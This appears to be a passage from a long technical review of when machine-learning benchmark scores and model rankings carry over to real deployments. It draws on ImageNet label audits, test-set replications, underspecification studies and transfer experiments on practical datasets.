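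The more accurate model is not necessarily the better one, since a model that classified everyone as healthy would be 99% accurate. Model B raises 792 fewer false alarms than model A but misses ten more patients, so model A is preferable if missing one patient is worse than raising about 79 false alarms. The comparison also depends on sensitivity and specificity carrying over. If the benchmark's patients came from a hospital and had more advanced disease than people in a screening programme, both models might miss more cases in screening than the table shows.

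### Why rankings need weaker assumptions than scores

A score carries over only if $R_Q(f)$ is close to $R_P(f)$, whereas a ranking carries over as long as the better model stays better. Under covariate shift, the difference between models $f$ and $g$ in the deployment is

$$R_Q(f) - R_Q(g) = \sum_x q(x)\,d(x),$$

where $d(x)$ is the expected error of $f$ on input $x$ minus that of $g$. If $f$ makes fewer errors on every kind of input, every $d(x)$ is negative and no change in the mix can reverse the ranking, though both error rates may rise sharply. A reversal requires each model to be better on something, as model A is on sick people and model B on healthy ones, and a large enough change in the mix. Rankings can even survive concept shift, as long as it harms the competing models about equally.

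Freiesleben and Zezulka place the difference between scores and rankings in a general framework adapted from educational testing. In their account, a score supports a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. They break ambitious conclusions into a chain of inferences, each with its own sufficient conditions.

| Inference | What one concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The measured error or rank holds for new data from the benchmark's source | Test data are independent of the model, come independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
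| Extrapolation | It holds on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It holds for the task in general | The learning problem captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | The best models' error is the lowest anyone could achieve | The models are diverse, the data plentiful, and the relevant inputs measured |
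| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly, and has no harmful wider effects |

Someone choosing a model for one deployment does not need to know how well it performs on a task in general. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021) distinguishes a learning problem, which consists of a particular dataset and metric, from a task, which people describe in general terms, such as image classification. A bank's handwritten forms and the cost of misreading them make up a learning problem. The bank therefore needs to extrapolate only from the benchmark to its own forms, and the conditions for a decision must then hold. Those conditions are easy to overlook because they have little to do with the model. For instance, an energy company that picks the top weather model on a benchmark still has to ask whether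 the metric reflects what forecasting mistakes cost it.

The predictability inference applies when every model scores low and the question is whether to deploy any of them. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes for American 15-year-olds from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for layoffs. Freiesleben and Zezulka think that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, which should be enough to worry an agency planning to use them to allocate help. They don't think the scores prove that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, since the survey was small for its 12,942 variables and missed things such as a teenager's support network.

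Like Hardt, they find that the evidence on ImageNet supports relying on model rankings far more than on absolute scores. But a ranking is reliable only if there is enough test data to distinguish the models. When the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge resampled its test data, the top model for predicting school grades changed in more than half of the samples. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* treats the stability of rankings as an open question, and expects methods that exploit accidental patterns in one dataset to lose their lead on others.

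### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models that are equally accurate on a benchmark may not be equally good in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

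Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, cases at first grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ measures how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

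D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test images, the 50 models had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

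The fall from 76% to 20% is the effect of the distribution shift. The shift alone should have affected the 50 models about equally, so the spread among them is the effect of underspecification. The size of the spread depends on the shift, and heavy pixelation is an extreme one. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings, the spread was only about twice as large as on comparable ImageNet images.

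The researchers also tested models meant for real use. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again varying only the seed. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In genetics, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from slightly different sets of gene variants. All did similarly well on British test subjects, but their ranking there had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people from other backgrounds. When models have similar benchmark scores, their ranking can therefore be almost useless elsewhere, even if large differences between models carry over.

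A leaderboard typically lists one trained copy of each model. A company that trains the same type of model on its own data gets a different copy, which may respond differently to unusual inputs. A company that deploys the listed copy avoids this uncertainty, but still can't tell from the score how that copy handles inputs that aren't in the benchmark. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests counting how many distinct models solve a problem equally well, as a guide to how far to trust any one of them.

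### How the data came about

Applying any of these conditions requires knowing how the deployment differs from the benchmark. Groh argues that the usual vocabulary of distribution shift is of limited help here, because such a shift is "merely a symptom" of changes in how people create, collect and curate data. He calls meaningful changes in that process "context shift" and names three sources: people may select data that leave out some groups, the world may change after the data are collected, as when smartphones replaced flip phones, or someone may alter inputs to cause errors.

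D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A statistical comparison of the original photographs with new ones would show, at most, that ink was rarer in the new ones. Someone who knew why the ink was there could have predicted the failure, because a system meant to help doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous will be given photographs of lesions that no one has marked yet.

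Groh's objection adds to the formal account more than it undermines it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had already listed biased selection and changing environments as causes of shift, separate from the shifts themselves. Groh also concedes that context shift, unlike distribution shift, can't be measured by comparing two datasets. Unlabelled inputs aren't enough to decide which formula applies, but knowing where the data came from helps. The formula then gives the size of the effect.

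### Conditions to check

A published error rate should carry over to a deployment if the following conditions hold:

1. The test items played no part in training or choosing the model, and there are enough of them to keep the margin of error small.
2. Every common kind of input in the deployment also appears in the benchmark, often enough to measure errors on it.
3. The same input has the same correct answer in both places.
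4. Kinds of input and categories of answer occur in similar proportions in both, or one knows the proportions in use and can reweight the results.
5. The metric reflects what different errors cost in the deployment.
6. The score belongs to the exact model that will go into use, or several trained copies perform alike on inputs resembling those in the deployment.

A ranking can carry over without the fourth condition if the same model leads on every major kind of input and in every category of answer. It can also carry over without the third if the change harms the competing models about equally. The leader's advantage should be larger than both the margin of error and the differences between training runs of the same model.

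## What audits of benchmark datasets show about curation

Whether a benchmark meets these conditions depends largely on choices its makers made before anyone ran a model on it. Researchers audit these choices by tracing where a dataset's items came from, inspecting them and sometimes relabelling them. Several teams have audited ImageNet. The name usually refers to the version built for a 2012 competition, which has 1,000 categories, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images.

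### Source and sampling

ImageNet's makers took their category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the makers entered each name and its synonyms into several search engines, sometimes with a broader term, as in "whippet dog". They also searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site. These sources supply photographs that somebody chose to publish, and the object tends to be in the centre of the picture. A camera on a robot or above a conveyor belt takes different pictures of the same objects.

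The photographs also come mostly from a few countries. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, cites an analysis of the larger ImageNet collection in 2011. The United States supplied 45% of the images, China 1% and India 1.2%, even though the makers had also searched in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The paper also cites a study which found that searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings and of everyday things such as spices.

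Search results can also be poor samples of a category. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 34 of the 50 validation images of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. A model could do well in this category by recognising one building. The training images labelled "canoe" mostly show canoes, but the validation images with that label all show kayaks. ImageNet's makers gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images, using a procedure meant to match the original one.

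Kisel and colleagues also confirmed that 797 validation images appear in the training set. Such duplicates normally inflate a score, because a model can memorise the answer. But in ImageNet, the training and validation copies have different labels, so a model that has memorised the training label gets the validation image wrong. Removing all exact duplicates raised the accuracy of two models by 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points.

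### Who is missing

For data about people, sampling also determines how much each group's errors affect the score. TIMIT, the speech dataset with only 26 Black speakers among its 630, was also 70% male, according to *Datasets*. Its makers recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing abnormalities but left them off the published disc. Suppose a speech recogniser got 40% of words wrong for Black speakers and 10% wrong for everyone else. Its average error across TIMIT's speakers would be about 11.2%, and a buyer comparing averages could easily overlook the 1.2-point difference.

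In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined two benchmarks of face photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. They then built a test set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a better balance of skin types and sexes. They used it to test three companies' commercial software for classifying faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

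A year later, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that public pressure led the three companies to reduce their errors. Both audits used official portraits of politicians, which are unusually clear, so they do not show how well the products work on poorly lit or badly angled faces.

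### Filtering

ImageNet's makers paid crowd workers to check the search results for each category. Workers saw a description of the category and a grid of candidate images, and selected every image that contained the object. The makers kept the images that a convincing majority had selected. This removed many wrong search results, but probably also photographs in which people could not agree on the object, which a deployed classifier has to handle too.

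In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and showed how much filtering matters. For one set, they kept only images whose label at least 70% of workers had confirmed. The top-5 accuracy of the 13 best models (the share of images whose label is among a model's five best guesses) was only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points lower on this set than on the original images, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. On a set that followed the original procedure more closely, accuracy fell by an amount that *Datasets* equates with about five years of progress in image classification.

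### Categories

Of the 1,000 categories, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. *Datasets* explains that researchers at the time wanted to make progress on problems with many similar categories, such as dog breeds. Including so many breeds gives dogs far more weight than most applications would. The list also dates quickly because it has a category for iPods but none for music players in general.

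Kisel and colleagues found overlapping categories in ImageNet, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's pictures show ordinary sunglasses. The "tiger cat" category includes domestic cats, South American wild cats and tigers. In all, the team identified 151 categories that overlap with others or tend to appear in the same pictures. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written category names, was 73.5% accurate on these and 86.6% accurate on the rest. Renaming "canoe" to "kayak" raised its accuracy on that category from 48% to 100%, because the pictures show kayaks, which the model could already recognise.

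### Labels and the metric

Each ImageNet image got its label from the search term used to find it. Crowd workers only confirmed whether that label applied, without knowing the other categories. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a worker shown a photograph of one and the name of another may well say yes. Tsipras and colleagues called this kind of question somewhat leading and tested its effect on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. They collected possible labels for each image from the original dataset and the predictions of ten models, then asked new workers about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, workers confirmed another label at least as often as the original.

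They then showed a second group of workers the most plausible labels side by side and asked them to label every object and pick the main one. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several categories. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object that did not match the original label.

The usual metric, top-1 accuracy, counts a model as right only if its best guess is the original label. By this measure, all the models tested scored about 10 points lower on images with several objects than on other images. When Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture, the difference almost disappeared. Top-5 accuracy also allows for several objects, but it is too generous on images with only one, since four of the five guesses can be wrong.

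Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. They kept the original label wherever six varied models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images to check. Five people judged the possible labels for each image. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the team dropped the other 3,163 images because no label survived. The original labels, scored against the new ones as if they were a model's predictions, were 90.0% accurate. Two existing models scored slightly higher.

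Some of the progress on ImageNet's original labels came from models learning how the dataset's makers had labelled the images. Most pictures in the "desktop computer" category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which all have their own categories. A model that picked at random among the valid labels would match the original one about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. Predicting which valid label the makers chose does not help identify what is in a photograph.

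The most recent relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is also the most thorough. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators checked every image, drew a box around each object and revised the category definitions as they went. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. A third of the images had more than one valid label. Volkov and colleagues estimate that labelling errors are even more common in six of the many other test sets that reuse ImageNet's images or categories.

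The new labels are also open to dispute. Volkov and colleagues found more images with several labels than any earlier study, partly because their annotators at first recorded every object they could find, even those only a few dozen pixels across. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelling studies and found that several had checked 57.2% of the validation images, but their labels all matched for only 33% of the set. Even a specialist could not identify 30% of the animals in the "mink" category with certainty.

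### Removing or keeping disputed images

An obvious remedy is to delete the images whose labels are in dispute, and Volkov and colleagues' results can be used to calculate how this would affect a score. Among the images that fit a category, their labels contradict the original ones for 4,150. By the new labels, EVA-02, the best of the ten models they tested, is 91.4% accurate on all the images that fit a category. It would be 96.8% accurate without the disputed images, because it gets only about a third of them right.

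The deleted images are probably harder than average, although some of EVA-02's errors may come from mistaken labels in its training data or in the new annotations. If a fifth of the photographs in a deployment were as hard as these, EVA-02's error rate there would be about 16%, compared with about 3% on the cleaned test. Reweighting the cleaned test's results could not correct this underestimate because the test contains no such images.

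If disputed images are kept with a single label each, models that give other valid answers score lower. Accepting several labels avoids this, but it requires many more judgements and makes crowded pictures easier, since a model can name any object in them. The new scores also cannot be compared with a decade of published ones. Volkov and colleagues expected good instructions and trained annotators to be enough, but they had to revise their guidelines repeatedly and were still checking their labels when they published.

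Both relabelling projects also left out images that fit no category. This is reasonable for comparing classifiers that must choose one of 1,000 answers, but deployed classifiers regularly receive pictures of things they have no category for. A test without such pictures can't measure how often a classifier confidently mislabels them.

### Language-model benchmarks

Language-model benchmarks are harder to audit because many are meant to measure broad abilities, such as reasoning, instead of performance on a specific task. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. They used a language model to screen out unsuitable papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks and their sources, the scoring,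 and the claims its makers drew from the results.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a person's question. About 41% used at least some tasks that the makers had invented for the test, and 28.5% used only such tasks. Items came from other benchmarks in 42.6% of the benchmarks and from human exams and similar sources in 38.2%. Only 17.1% chose any of their items by random sampling from a defined set of tasks, the method closest to Brunswik's representative design.

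Exam questions reused in benchmarks keep features that made sense for the original candidates. The American mathematics exam AIME does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that results on AIME questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have trouble with.

The review also reports that 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but in the detailed answers this figure consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23 cases involved a comparison with results from a more realistic setting, such as helping doctors in practice. The reviewers' judgements are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would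 produce. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Can any dataset represent general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that better curation could not make a benchmark a test of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, and adding more would not make the claim true. Datasets are also finite, and they reflect the time, place and purposes of their makers. Raji and colleagues use two examples: ImageNet, which one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a set of tests meant to measure general language understanding. A test of general understanding would need tasks derived from a theory of what understanding requires, but GLUE's makers asked colleagues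 for suggestions and narrowed down the 30 they received mainly by practical criteria such as licensing and file format.

Other audits support the point about purposes. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Scheuerman and colleagues studied the publications behind 114 computer vision datasets and concluded that their makers valued universality over context and efficiency over care. Amandalynne Paullada, Raji and colleagues had already surveyed research on datasets in *Data and Its (Dis)contents* (2020) and criticised the field for undervaluing the work of making them.

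The usual reply is that a benchmark doesn't have to represent the world if it ranks methods usefully. *Datasets* notes that the scientific questions in machine learning are mostly about algorithms, not the populations behind the data. It hypothesizes that removing every image with people in it would hardly change ImageNet's ranking of models.

The reply leaves the original argument largely intact. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined tasks, but object to presenting them as measures of general ability. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, they reject the conceptualization inference, which someone choosing a model for one deployment does not need. Their argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims, based on a GLUE score, that a model understands language, but a weaker reason to doubt that the higher-scoring of two models will also do better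 on similar texts.

### Whether a flaw changes the choice of model

An audit that only counts flaws can't show whether they affect a ranking. Wrong labels, like concept shift, may lower all the models' scores about equally and so leave the ranking unchanged. To find out, someone has to score the models again on corrected data.

Beyer and colleagues compared the scores of 29 models on the original and new ImageNet labels, from AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, to the best of 2020. The new labels reversed the order of only two pairs of neighbouring models, each less than half a point apart on the original labels. However, the leaders' advantage shrank. A one-point gain on the original labels corresponded to a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, and 0.51 points among the stronger half.

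Volkov and colleagues compared newer and more varied models. The three weakest of the ten, all general-purpose chat models that accept images, kept the same ranks.

| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Rank, original labels | Rank, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 3 | 5 |
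| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | 7 | 6 |

The three SigLIP models were trained on images paired with text and gained between 2.3 and 3.0 points. The other four were trained on ImageNet's labels and gained at most 1.2 points, probably because they had already learned the dataset's labelling patterns. The chat models gained 5 to 6 points, which cut the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 from 18.8 points to 13.7. Labelling errors are therefore most likely to mislead someone who compares models with different kinds of training, since the errors do not lower all their scores equally.

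A buyer who wanted the most accurate model would have chosen EVA-02 with either set of labels. A buyer limited to a smaller model might have preferred EfficientNetV2 to SigLIP2 because it led by 1.3 points with the original labels, but with the new labels it trails by 0.2 points, a difference too small to matter. Both sets of labels describe the same photographs, taken in 2012 or earlier. If the buyer's own photographs look different, neither ranking shows which model would do better on them.

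## Experiments that rebuild or replace the test data

Relabelling changes the answers in a benchmark but keeps its photographs. To find out whether a ranking of models holds on other photographs, researchers test many models on both the benchmark and a second dataset. They plot each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the benchmark. The points lie on the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, if absolute scores carry over, and on some other rising line if only the ranking does. The slope of that line is the number of percentage points a model gains on the new data for each percentage point it gains on the benchmark.

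Some experiments run trained models unchanged on new images of the same categories, as a company does when it deploys a downloaded model. Others take only the architecture, the design of the neural network, and train it on the new data. This is closer to picking a type of model from a leaderboard and training it for the company's own task.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had competed on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested whether tuning models to these images had inflated the scores, by repeating the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as possible. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind the original. Two of the researchers,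 both graduate students, stood in for the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid crowd workers to check them.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a method from before deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order hardly changed. These lines fit the results well:

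$$\begin{aligned}\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} &= 1.69 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\% \\ \text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} &= 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%\end{aligned}$$

Two models with 75% and 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet images would score about 63% and 69% on the new ones, so the better model's lead would grow slightly.

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. With $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ as a model's error on the old and new test images, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ as its expected error on the sources of those images,

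$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The last bracket is chance, which with 10,000 images accounts for about one point either way. The first is the effect of tuning models against the old test images. Newer models' scores fell the least, but they should have fallen the most if tuning were the main cause, because the designers of those models had learned the most from earlier results. The most likely cause is therefore the middle bracket, a difference between the two sources. However, the researchers acknowledge that the plot would not reveal the effect of tuning if it had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

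Someone choosing a model can conclude that years of reuse had not spoiled these two rankings, but that small leads were unreliable. The top ImageNet model on the original test, with 82.9% accuracy, fell to third place on the new images, and the fourth, with 82.5%, rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new images. The original scores were poor predictors of accuracy even on new photographs from the same website, where the original leader's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%.

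### Why accuracy fell

An image's selection frequency is the share of crowd workers who confirm its label. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, using a different rule for each. On a set of the ten most often confirmed images in each category, models' average top-1 accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. It was 3.2 points lower on a set of images that at least 70% of workers had confirmed, and 11.8 points lower on a set designed to match the selection frequencies of the original images. The researchers had removed incorrect images from all three sets by hand, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the 14-point spread, which is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested.

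The matched set should have been as hard as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to noise in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was partly due to chance. The new candidates came straight from a Flickr search and were worse on average than ImageNet's images, which had already passed one check. A candidate with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to owe it to chance than an ImageNet image with the same frequency. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If every coin is tossed ten times, a few fair ones will come up heads each time and match the records of the rigged coins.

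In a simplified model of the matching, with $n$ workers judging each image, a share $(\alpha+\beta)/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set resembles the unfiltered candidates, and the rest resembles ImageNet's images. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. If both are 2 and ten workers judge each image, 29% of the new set resembles the unfiltered candidates.

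To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the matched ones, whereas in the first measurement it had been slightly higher for the matched ones. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, which removes most of the evidence that better models lose less on harder images.

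The correction explains the drop, but a buyer should not expect to lose only 3.6 points, because models made many more errors on slightly less obvious photographs and a deployed classifier receives unfiltered ones. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found a similar effect when they rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, using only the captions to choose images. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the rebuilt version. Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing images by appearance favours stereotypical examples and gives less variety than choosing by caption.

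### Why the order can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$ and gets an image right with probability $\Phi(s_j - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its accuracy is then

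$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

Two classifiers with skills of 1.4 and 0.9 have accuracies of 84% and 74% on images with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the average difficulty $\mu$ rises to 0.5, their accuracies fall to 74% and 61%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, as on the new CIFAR-10 images, and no change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ can make the other classifier more accurate. Plotting $\Phi^{-1}$ of the new accuracies against $\Phi^{-1}$ of the original ones puts classifiers exactly on a straight line.

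The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that one number can describe a classifier's skill and that the same images are hard for all classifiers. If one model is better at blurred images and another at crowded ones, changing the mix of images can reverse their ranking, as with the two screening models in the disease example.

### Accuracy on the line, and the exceptions

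Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how far the pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. After applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies, they measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that a straight line accounts for. $R^2$ was above 0.99 on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet sets. Changing a model's settings, training duration or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

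Two of their shifts came from practical applications. One set of models was trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013. On images from 2016 to 2018, accuracy in each model's worst region followed a line with an $R^2$ of 0.984. Other models identified animals in photographs from wildlife cameras that were absent from the training data. $R^2$ was 0.881 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained only on wildlife photographs, and the two groups followed different lines. A single ranking could therefore mislead an organisation that compares models from both groups.

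The linear relationship disappeared for a medical task, detecting tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan samples. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor training on ImageNet first removed the variation. The ranking would therefore give a hospital almost no help in choosing among models with similar scores.

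Accuracy elsewhere can even fall as benchmark accuracy rises. Suppose most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on a benchmark of such pictures and the worse it does on a cow in a desert. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this inverse relationship in several real datasets, and pointed out that selecting models by benchmark accuracy will then necessarily miss those that perform best elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant input features can be enough to make the relationship negative. For linear classifiers, they proved a lower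 bound on the resulting error.

In that case, the many plots that show a rising line need explaining. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the choice of test data is responsible. Many popular domain generalization benchmarks contain no shift that makes a misleading shortcut harmful, so they cannot detect the failure they are meant to test for. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that averaging over varied images can hide a reversal. A search of widely used test sets found groups of related images on which models with higher benchmark accuracy were less accurate, and some of these groups made up more than half of the set.

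Because the search looked for reversals, it can't show how often a deployment would consist mostly of such images. But it does give a buyer a reason to check whether the benchmark's pictures contain a clue that will be missing or misleading in use, like the ink marks around the skin lesions. If they do, a high score is suspect. If they don't, and the task stays the same, the evidence from satellite images suggests the ranking will probably last for some years.

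### A dataset designed to differ from ImageNet

In the experiments above, the new test data had the same categories as the training data. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether a very different dataset would have led researchers to the same architectures. Like ImageNet, ImageNot has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but the two share no categories. Its images come from LAION, and a language model chose them by how closely their captions matched the category's dictionary definition. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. Salaudeen and Hardt trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, and it was right 97% of the time.

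Researchers trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent designs, and tested them on other ImageNot images. Because they knew how the models ranked on ImageNet, they might have kept tuning a model until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they fixed the tuning budget in advance, made it equal for all models, and widened the search only if a model failed to train. The nine models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both. Plotting each model's accuracy relative to AlexNet's on one dataset against the other gave a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

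The result supports Hardt's claim, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings are mainly what carries over from a benchmark to other settings. It also suggests that ranking models does not require clean labels. But the nine architectures are milestones, most of them well apart in accuracy, and the researchers warn that models of similar ability have overlapping margins of error. They also limit their claim to benchmarks as a tool for scientific progress. A buyer can conclude that an architecture that does much better than another on ImageNet will probably also do better on another large collection of web images, even one with different categories and poor labels.

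Hardt doubts rankings of language models for another reason besides the effect of averaging over many tasks. The models learn from so much web text that a worse one may score higher because its training data included material close to the test. He suggests training every candidate briefly on the same task-specific data before comparing them, but companies that use models off the shelf seldom do this.

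### Six practical datasets

Hardt also writes that "the better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is elsewhere, too". Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested this on images that people had collected to classify, not copied from the web. They took 19 architectures trained on ImageNet, with accuracies there of 57% to 83%, and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on each new task. They searched extensively for the best training settings for each architecture.

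Across all 19 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on the new tasks. Most of the gain came from moving beyond the weakest architectures. The table gives results for models with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy, with every metric on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
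| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin lesions | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A model that scores ten points higher on ImageNet would gain about three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

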